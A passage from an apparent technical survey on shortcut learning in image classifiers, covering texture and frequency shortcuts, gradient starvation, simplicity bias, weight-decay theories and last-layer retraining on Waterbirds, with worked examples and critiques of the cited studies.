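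These results weaken the claim that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture, because changing the size and variability of the features can reverse which one a network prefers. They do not show that networks trained on ImageNet treat texture and shape alike. Fur covers much more of a photograph than the outline of an ear and changes less with the animal's pose, so a network with no built-in preference for texture could still learn to rely on fur. Wolff and Wolff's finding of equal preference is also based on only ten drawn features and one network design, and they measured size only by the number of pixels.

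### Simple and complex features in a network trained on photographs

In a 2024 study of feature complexity, Fel and colleagues looked for a similar preference in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, each a direction in the activations. They then measured how early in the network a linear probe could read each one:

$$K=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell$$

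Here $I_\ell$ is the amount of information about the feature that the probe can extract from layer $\ell$, and $n$ is the number of layers. In a hypothetical four-layer network, if the information is 0.9 at every layer, then $K$ is 0.1 and the feature is simple. If the values are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 from the first layer to the last, then $K$ is 0.75, because the network needs nearly all its layers to compute the feature.

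The simple features included detectors for lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Many features of medium complexity responded to people, although ImageNet has no general class for people. The network built complex features gradually, but it computed simple ones early and passed them on almost unchanged through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and when a probe could read it. Fel and colleagues measured each feature's importance by its average contribution to the logits. Important features were not especially simple after the first of 90 passes through the training images, but by the end of training, simple features were clearly more important on average.

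The network may seem to favour simple features partly because training simplifies the features it relies on most. During training, the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off, but the most important 1% became simpler, as if their computation had moved to earlier layers. The study also did not control for how predictive each feature was, so colours such as sky blue might contribute a lot because they help to separate many classes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity measure assumes each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which is clearly untrue early in training.

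### Frequency shortcuts

Whether a feature is simple also depends on the other classes. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues generated images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. ResNet-18 learned this class first whichever band they used, even the highest. Networks can therefore start with any frequencies that clearly separate the classes, and do not always learn broad patterns before fine ones.

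Next they trained ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time to see how much the loss rose, then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. They call such a set a frequency shortcut if it is enough to produce the label. The table gives results after this filtering. The first figure is the share of the class's pictures that the network still recognised, and the figure in brackets is the share of pictures from other classes that it wrongly gave that label.

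| Training pictures | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% (12%) | 54% (19%) | 80% (4%) |
| Altered with AutoAugment | 26% (1%) | 18% (6%) | 22% (1%) |
| Altered with AugMix | 16% (1%) | 88% (24%) | 34% (3%) |
| Repainted in other styles | 6% (0%) | 6% (6%) | 98% (55%) |

AutoAugment and AugMix randomly combine changes such as rotation and altered colours. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Repainting the pictures, which makes texture unreliable, nearly removed both shortcuts but produced a shape-based one for Siamese cats. The 98% for that shortcut is partly due to the filter's effect on pictures in general, since filtering for "Siamese cat" made the network give that label to over half of the pictures of other things (see the bracketed figures).

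The standard network also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.84% confidence, and a horse "ox". Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that it relied on stripes and learned little about the zebra's shape. The first result is good evidence that stripes are enough for the "zebra" label, but the network's ten classes included neither people nor horses, so it could not have labelled either image correctly.

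Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched all of ImageNet for frequency shortcuts by testing random groups of frequencies and narrowing down the best ones. This took 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for testing frequencies one by one, and it also catches frequencies that matter only in combination. They found shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers, mostly corresponding to textures. The networks did well on classes with shortcuts in new test sets that preserved texture, but badly on drawings, cartoons and other renditions. A network can therefore do well on unfamiliar images because its shortcut still works on them.

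### Ten classes or a thousand

The earlier frequency study predicted that shortcuts would be worse in datasets with more classes, because a harder task would push a network more strongly towards quick solutions. But on the full ImageNet, the network could barely recognise many classes from their best 5% of frequencies. A cue that separates ten classes may be of little use for separating a thousand. If only one class in ten usually appears on grass, then grass identifies it. ImageNet has many breeds of dog that people photograph on grass, so seeing grass still leaves many possible classes.

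In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers on the features of a frozen image encoder that had learned from first-person video without labels. One classifier learned the ten classes of the small STL10 dataset, and the other learned ImageNet's thousand classes. On the same pictures of cars and aeroplanes, Grad-CAM heatmaps for the ten-class classifier often highlighted grass or sky, while those for the thousand-class classifier highlighted wheels and wings.

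Because the encoder was the same, the difference must come from how the final layer weighted its features. But the two classifiers also learned from different photographs, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. The evidence is a few heatmaps, and no test removed the grass or the wheels. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that results from ten-class datasets such as CIFAR-10 apply to ImageNet. More classes do not remove every contextual shortcut, as the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet show.

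### CNNs, transformers and learning rates

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared network designs by adding a 4-pixel-wide white square to small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, with the square's position indicating the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the square and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy, followed by fully connected networks and then CNNs. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, increased the dependence on the square.

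*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, a follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), also used brightness as a cue. CNNs trained at lower learning rates were less likely to depend entirely on the shortcuts. Transformers almost entirely ignored the real content of the pictures, particularly if they lacked positional encodings, the numbers that specify each patch's position in the image. Without those numbers, a transformer has difficulty detecting how the strokes of a digit fit together, which may be why it relied so heavily on the planted cue.

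The ranking probably depends on the cue. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it can't easily use the absolute position of a white square, while a transformer with positional encodings receives position directly. Transformers also tend to need more training images than these small datasets provide. The ranking can reverse in photographs. Noise on a background feature of the loggerhead turtle reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than twice as much as a vision transformer's. Suhail and Sethi leave natural shortcuts and larger models to future work.

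### How far the results apply to photographs

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested their account on more natural images with the bird task, which provides the best evidence that availability matters in photographs. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than the best possible classifier's would have.

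That comparison is somewhat unfair because the best classifier is given the true type of bird, while the network had to learn to recognise birds from about 1,200 pictures. A network that still recognises birds poorly does better by using a reliable background. The result shows that the background was easier to learn from those pictures, but not that the network would still rely more on it than on the bird after learning to recognise birds well.

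Their other tests are more convincing because they changed the background's availability while keeping its predictivity fixed. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird. The same kinds of change affected a ResNet-50 with features from ImageNet training, so the effect is not limited to small networks trained from scratch. But the pictures were composites of cut-out birds and separate backgrounds, and blur or noise may also destroy information the network could have used.

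Networks therefore seem to make more use of large, consistent and easily extracted features in photographs too. The rankings of colour, shape and texture carry over less well, because they change with how the images are drawn. The exact points at which one feature overtakes another, such as when a circle has four times the area of a square, also carry over less well.

Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate in photographs, where researchers have to measure both instead of setting them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another. In the bird pictures, the fact that most of the birds were landbirds acted as another shortcut. Predicting the "park bench" label for the lynx from such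 experiments would require knowing how reliably planks indicate benches in ImageNet, and how much more easily the network can detect planks than a lynx.

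## Why gradient descent favours one feature over another

In the experiments on artificial images, networks relied too heavily on features that were large or easy to extract, even when another feature predicted the label just as well. Part of this preference comes from the arithmetic of training and appears even in a classifier with only two weights.

### Two features that are always right

Suppose a classifier has to separate photographs of lynxes ($y=+1$) from photographs of benches ($y=-1$). It receives two numbers for each photograph, $3y$ for the background and $y$ for the object. Either number predicts the label perfectly, but the background is three times as strong. With a weight $w_b$ for the background and $w_o$ for the object, the score in favour of the correct class is

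$$m=3w_b+w_o$$

The logistic loss, which is the two-class version of cross-entropy, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Both weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent changes them by

$$\Delta w_b\;\propto\;3\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \Delta w_o\;\propto\;1\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong class. This error starts at 50% and falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. Updates to both weights are proportional to this error, but the background's strength makes its update three times as large, so $w_b$ is always three times $w_o$. The score then multiplies $w_b$ by 3 again, so the background contributes nine times as much to the score as the object does.

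When the score reaches 5, the background contributes 4.5 and the object 0.5. The error signal has fallen to about 0.7%, so learning has nearly stopped. If the classifier is then shown a lynx on a background typical of benches, the score for the correct class is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the classifier assigns a probability of about 98% to "bench".

If the classifier had trained on the object alone for the same number of steps, the object's contribution would have reached about 2.6 instead of 0.5. The contribution stayed small because learning the background used up the error signal that would have increased it, not because the object was a poor predictor.

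Training for longer does not help. Reaching a score of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. The two features then contribute 9 and 1, so the misplaced lynx scores −8 and the classifier is even more confident in the wrong answer. More photographs of the same kind change the weights in the same 3 to 1 ratio, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, preserves that ratio.

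An exception in the training data does help. At a score of −4, a lynx on a bench background has an error signal of 98%, so it changes the weights almost 150 times as much as an ordinary photograph does.

This is compatible with the finding of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that networks computing only weighted sums had almost no shortcut bias, because the features in their experiments sometimes disagreed with the label. The error signal therefore never disappeared, and a linear classifier could keep adjusting its weights until it reached the best balance. In the lynx example, both features predict the label perfectly, and the classifier stops with whatever weights it has when the loss gets small.

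A background does not have to be perfect to get ahead early on, however. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature grows faster at the start of training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ measures how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. With strengths of 3 and 1, a background has the early advantage if it matches the label in more than two thirds of the photographs.

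### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which features that appear often in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths in deep networks.

They used a standard simplification, the neural tangent kernel. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a weighted sum of the weight changes. The network then behaves like the two-weight classifier, except that its "features" are directions in a very large space, each with a strength $s_j$ that the data and the starting weights determine. If $z_j^*$ is the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training, feature 1 starves feature 2 when

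$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

In other words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2, although feature 2 itself has not changed.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that feature 1 starves feature 2 of gradient when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and some training examples contain both. If every example contained only one of the features, each feature would get its error signal from different examples, and the two would not compete. The proof covers two classes and two features that overlap slightly. Its loss includes weight decay, and the result describes the end point of training, so within this model neither weight decay nor longer training removes the starvation.

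One experiment illustrated the effect with points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one per class. When a vertical line could not quite separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a vertical line could just separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

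Trying the remedy that the theory suggests is also a way to test it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large logits, which reduces the benefit of growing more confident in a feature the network already uses. They trained networks to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. On coloured images with no digit, the networks trained with and without the penalty both still followed the colour, but the one with the penalty was much less confident. The penalty apparently led the network to use the digit's shape as well as its colour.

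This is encouraging for the theory, but it is not a clean test. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and there was a good statistical reason for an ordinary network to rely on it. They also used the test images to choose the training settings. The penalty could not help the two-weight classifier, because every photograph in that example contains the two features in the same proportion, so any loss that depends only on the score pushes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

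### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent can favour a feature because of its strength. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) held strength roughly constant and varied the complexity of the rule each feature requires. They defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label from that feature as well as possible.

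The simplest feature is a number that is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a classifier needs four thresholds. Either feature can predict the label perfectly.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling one feature's values among the test examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. If the network then does no better than guessing, it depended entirely on that feature. If its logits hardly change, it did not use the feature.

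Networks trained on one linear feature and 49 slab features ignored all 49. Shuffling every slab feature at once did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, while shuffling the linear feature reduced them to guessing. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way with 249 slab features. When the linear feature was removed, the same networks learned the slabs well from the same number of examples, so they had not ignored the slabs for lack of ability or data.

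The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, so that one class showed a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs classified these images perfectly. Shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to about chance. Yet one of the CNNs could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

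In one experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of the 49 complex features (7-slabs) was always right. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the roughly 2,000 where the simple feature was wrong instead of learning a rule that covered them all.

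Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, using a 3-slab feature that is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other. At the start of training, examples at +1 and −1 push a small weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, while the linear feature always pushes in the same direction. After a few steps, the network classifies almost perfectly using the linear feature, and its weights for the slab have hardly changed.

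Demonstrations of simplicity bias are limited because they use semi-synthetic data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is because features are hard to define in other data. They rigorously defined the bias and proved it for networks with one hidden layer. An ImageNet photograph has no digit pasted above the object, and a single threshold on its background rarely predicts the label perfectly, so classifiers trained on photographs probably seldom ignore the object completely.

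### A shortcut that hides an XOR rule

The proofs so far either treat the network as nearly linear or follow only the first few steps of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows both layers of a nonlinear network for much longer.

Each example in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Hermann and Lampinen used this kind of rule for their hard feature. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share $q$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on batches of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise the examples.

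Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone, so while their weights are small, the pushes from different examples cancel, as they do for the slab. The pushes on the shortcut's weight do not cancel, because if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 90% push the weight in one direction and 10% in the other.

LaBonte and Muthukumar found that training goes through three stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each hidden neuron's weight for the shortcut takes on the sign that lets it help the prediction.
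2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they get a head start smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 if the list has 10,000 numbers.
3. Most examples now have a high score for the correct label, so the error signal fades. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

According to the theorem, the trained network is right on nearly all examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all the exceptions, with probability approaching one as $d$ grows.

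Earlier work showed that, without a shortcut, a network of this kind learns XOR from about $d$ examples, multiplied by some power of $\log d$. With the shortcut, that many examples are no longer enough. If the starting weights are very small, even a number of examples that grows as a higher power of $d$ can be too few. The theorem does not give a number that would be enough.

The result holds only for large batches, small starting weights, and a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, staying well below $1/\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition on exceptions only for the last stage, and their simulations suggest that the outcome changes without it. When a large enough fixed share of the examples were exceptions, several neurons eventually learned the XOR rule, while others kept the shortcut.

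The explanation is that exceptions limit how confident the shortcut can make the network. Its growth stops when the score for the correct label on ordinary examples reaches

$$\gamma=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With 10% exceptions this is about 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 90%. Enough error signal then remains for XOR. For a single idealised neuron whose XOR weight starts at size $w_0$, the time until XOR overtakes the shortcut is

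$$\tau=\frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2q(1-q)\,\gamma}$$

measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. Taking $w_0=0.01$, the formula gives about 13 with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. The exact times mean little for a whole network, because the derivation leaves out how neurons affect one another, but the trend is plausible. The rarer the exceptions, the longer the network depends on the shortcut alone.

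### Leaving a shortcut through weight decay

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) offer a more optimistic account, in which a network can abandon a shortcut after fitting the training data. Many settings of the weights fit the same data. Truong and Truong assume that settings based on a shortcut have larger weights because they concentrate the evidence in a few directions, while settings based on the real structure of the data spread it over many. Once the loss is close to zero, weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights and slowly moves the network towards settings with smaller weights.

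If $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ are the sums of squared weights for the shortcut and the structured solution, the number of steps this takes is, up to a constant factor,

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. With $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=0.1$ and a tenfold difference between the sums, $T$ is about 23,000 steps. Doubling the weight decay halves the wait. The account therefore predicts that a network keeps its shortcut under weak decay, leaves it after a delay under moderate decay, and fails to learn much at all under strong decay.

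Truong and Truong tested this mainly on CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured border that matched the class in 95% of the training set. The table gives accuracy on test pictures without borders. Batch normalisation, in the last column, rescales each feature map according to its values across the batch.

| Weight decay | Small CNN | ResNet-18, no normalisation | ResNet-18, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
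| Weak (0.001–0.01) | 58–69% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| Moderate (0.05–0.3) | 55–58% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Strong (0.5–1.0) | 26–44% | 49.5% | 74.7% |

The two ResNets did best with moderate weight decay, as predicted, though each of their figures comes from one run. The small CNN, which was the main test, did best with weak weight decay, where the shortcut was predicted to persist. The predicted relation between the delay and the strength of weight decay also did not hold on CIFAR-10.

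Networks with smaller weights did not reliably use the border less, either. The weights of a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation shrank as much as those of the one with batch normalisation, but it scored only 50.5%. This result reveals a gap in the proof, which tracks the total size of the weights but does not show that a network with smaller weights uses the object.

In another test, the researchers kept weight decay fixed and varied how often the border matched the class. Accuracy on images without borders fell from 78.2% when the border matched half the time to 10.2%, no better than guessing, when it always matched. They attribute this drop to a larger gap between the two kinds of solution. Gradient starvation explains it at least as well, since a border that always matches leaves no exceptions to keep producing an error signal.

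On photographs of birds and faces, stronger weight decay did not improve accuracy for the groups where the shortcut fails. Truong and Truong reply that the theory applies only where weight size cleanly separates the two kinds of solution, and that weight size does not separate them cleanly on these photographs. They may be right, but they introduced this condition to explain their experimental results, so it needs testing on new data.

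The main difficulty is the assumption about size. In the lynx example, a classifier would need a weight of 5/3 to reach a score of 5 if it used only the background, and a weight of 5 if it used only the object. Weight decay penalises the squared weight, which is about 2.8 for the background and 25 for the object, so it would favour the background. Truong and Truong are inconsistent about this, giving the shortcut the larger weights in their formal definition but the smaller ones in their argument for why networks find the shortcut first.

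### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Longer training | More data with the same correlation | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight classifier | Balance stays at 9 to 1 | No change | Balance stays at 9 to 1 |
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Does not restore the weaker feature | No specific prediction | Does not prevent starvation |
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | No effect in experiments | Quantity of data was not the obstacle | No effect in experiments |
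| XOR theorem (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | No help over the period proved, but may help later if exceptions are common enough | The amount that suffices without a shortcut is too little | Not covered |
| Norm-based account (Truong and Truong) | Helps after a delay | No specific prediction | Moderate decay drives the change |

The accounts conflict most clearly over weight decay. This may be because Shah and colleagues usually stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, about when Truong and Truong would expect a network to start leaving its shortcut. But this cannot explain all of their results. In the experiment with the 95% feature, weight decay above 0.0005 kept the networks from memorising the exceptions, and their accuracy was still 95% after 10 million updates. By Truong and Truong's formula, a tenfold gap would close in about 46,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay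 of 0.0005. The most likely explanation is that a rule with six thresholds needs larger weights than a rule with one, in which case weight decay favours the shortcut.

The results on data are easier to reconcile. Extra examples give a network reason to learn more than the shortcut only if some of them are exceptions to it and the network cannot memorise those exceptions. The networks in the XOR simulations never saw the same example twice, and they could learn the better rule. Shah and colleagues' networks saw the same 40,000 examples repeatedly and memorised the exceptions. A larger training set might have changed that result by making memorisation harder.

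Researchers also disagree about how the randomness of SGD affects which features a network favours. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats the training examples as players in a game and concludes that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favours core features. The XOR theorem does not directly contradict this, because its batches are so large that little randomness remains. Shah and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with it. They tried batches as small as four examples, and even the best of their 180 combinations of settings left the networks dependent on the simple feature. The game-theoretic proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts specialised for different features, and a network that has never learned the slabs may have no such part for SGD to favour.

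Gradient descent may not be the only cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research which found that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, because of activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. On that view, the bias towards simple functions is part of the network's design, and changing the training procedure would do little to reduce it. Both explanations could be partly right, since an untrained network may give simple features a small advantage that gradient descent then enlarges.

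Shah and colleagues showed in one experiment that a network's design alone does not determine which features it uses. They took a network that already used slab features and continued training it on data that also contained the linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature but also kept using the slabs, which networks of the same design had ignored when trained on the same data from random weights.

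## Whether the ignored object is still represented, and how to make it count

A feature adds its activity multiplied by its weight to a class's logit, so a lynx can lose to a bridge in two ways. The network may have no feature that responds to lynxes, in which case no choice of weights can help. Or it may have such features but give them little weight, as gradient descent tends to do when a stronger feature already fits the training labels. In the second case, changing the final layer could be enough. (Cropping to the object changes neither. It takes the planks out of one picture and leaves the network as it was.)

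### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Most research on this question uses the Waterbirds dataset, the source of the bird pictures in several earlier experiments. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph from one collection and pasted onto a land or water scene from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background. There are roughly 3,500 landbirds on land and 1,050 waterbirds on water, but only about 185 landbirds on water and 55 waterbirds on land.

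Average accuracy hides errors on the rare combinations of bird and background, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations. A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on average and 0% on the worst group.

### Refitting the final layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. The table gives the networks' worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

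| Training pictures | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained on data with no exceptions recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. It had features for birds, which were outweighed only when the background was misleading. When a bird was pasted onto a background, the logits for the combined picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

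Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, changes only the final layer:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then freeze everything before the final layer.
2. Collect a small set of pictures that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from all four groups.
3. Run these pictures through the frozen network and record the 2,048 numbers that reach the final layer.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one to those numbers, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
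5. Compare the worst-group accuracy of the old and new classifiers on the same test pictures.

The two-weight classifier that separated lynxes from benches shows why this can work. It had a weight of 1.5 for a background of strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 for an object of strength 1. In balanced data, every photograph with a matching background has a counterpart with a misleading one, and the loss for the pair is

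$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(w_o+3w_b)}\big)+\ln\big(1+e^{-(w_o-3w_b)}\big)$$

With the old weights this is about 4.02. Setting the background weight $w_b$ to zero lowers it to 0.95, and zero is the best value for any object weight $w_o$. The object still predicts every label, so $w_o$ then grows. But if the object's number never reached the final layer, $w_o$ would have nothing to multiply.

On the standard Waterbirds data, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the new classifier benefits less from backgrounds that match the bird. In a task of recognising blond hair, where gender was the shortcut, refitting raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 46.9% to 88.3%.

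Kirichenko and colleagues also experimented with images that stack a simple digit above a harder picture, which Shah and colleagues had used to show simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label in training, a ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst group, as if it had never learned the lower half. Yet when the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a linear classifier could identify it from the network's features with high accuracy. When the lower half showed a car or truck, this worked only if the digit did not match the label in at least 1% of the training images. So whether the network learned the harder feature depended on how hard that feature was and whether the shortcut ever failed.

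The results for texture are less encouraging. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in other styles, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gives a shape bias of 81.4%, so the final layer accounts for only part of the preference for texture. Refitting it this way also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

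### What determines the quality of the features

If the features are adequate, methods that train the whole network to resist shortcuts may succeed because they produce a better final layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* using Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for Group DRO. After they refitted both final layers on balanced data, it was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90% for Group DRO. Across their six image and text datasets, no such method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once they had refitted the final layer.

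The choice of network and its pretraining mattered much more. On three of the four image tasks, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, and CNNs and vision transformers followed the same trend. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet reached 97.2% on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive.

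Researchers disagree about how weight decay affects shortcuts, but it seems to act mainly on the final layer. On the blond-hair task, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the final layer was refitted and the highest afterwards.

Waterbirds is weak evidence about whether a network would learn the object from data that contains a strong shortcut, because most of the bird features came from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a final layer on top of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%. Training the network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. Training on the task itself helped more with satellite images and chest X-rays, though on the X-rays refitting the final layer often brought no improvement.

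### What a successful probe shows

A refitted final layer is a linear probe, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the original network uses it. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.1 for lynxes and −0.1 for everything else, and the final layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could give it a weight of 50 and recognise every lynx, but deleting the neuron would not change any of the original network's labels.

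A failed probe is not conclusive either, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, such as the exclusive-or of two features. A probe's success may also have nothing to do with the training under study, as with the ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds.

### Evidence that the shortcut stays in the features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer re-training to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), they questioned the method's assumption that a network trained in the ordinary way has learned enough about every feature.

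One of their tasks was to tell malignant from benign skin tumours. Nearly half of the benign training pictures contained a coloured patch, and no malignant one did. They gave each neuron $i$ in the penultimate layer a spurious score,

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|b_{ij}\cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the hottest region of the neuron's Grad-CAM heatmap for picture $j$, and $m_j$ is the region that the patch or background covers. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the hot region lies on the spurious feature.

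| Network and task | Worst group before | Worst group after refitting | Average spurious score before | Average spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, tumours | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, tumours | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Refitting the final layer set between 37% and 89% of its weights to zero, but the neurons that remained had almost the same spurious scores as before, so refitting had not picked out the neurons that respond to the tumour or the bird. Le and colleagues conclude that refitting works by combining neurons differently and does not remove what the network learned about the shortcut.

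That finding is compatible with a classifier that no longer depends on the background. If one neuron responds to bird plus background and another to background alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the bird. Both neurons would score high, and the classifier would need both. Also, the scores come from Grad-CAM heatmaps of only 50 training pictures.

Removing parts of the network gives stronger evidence. Le and colleagues searched the tumour network for connections it could lose if it no longer had to classify benign pictures that contained a patch. Pruning these connections removed most of the patch's influence, since the network then did about equally well with and without it. But accuracy on malignant tumours without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so the same connections had also carried information about malignancy. Deleting connections that carry both kinds of information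 therefore reduces the network's use of the object as well as the shortcut.

They also warn that refitting will fail if the network has learned too little about the object, and that high overall accuracy can hide this. The cars and trucks in the stacked images are an example. It is still unclear how often this happens in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, because the most favourable results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

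### What each repair changes

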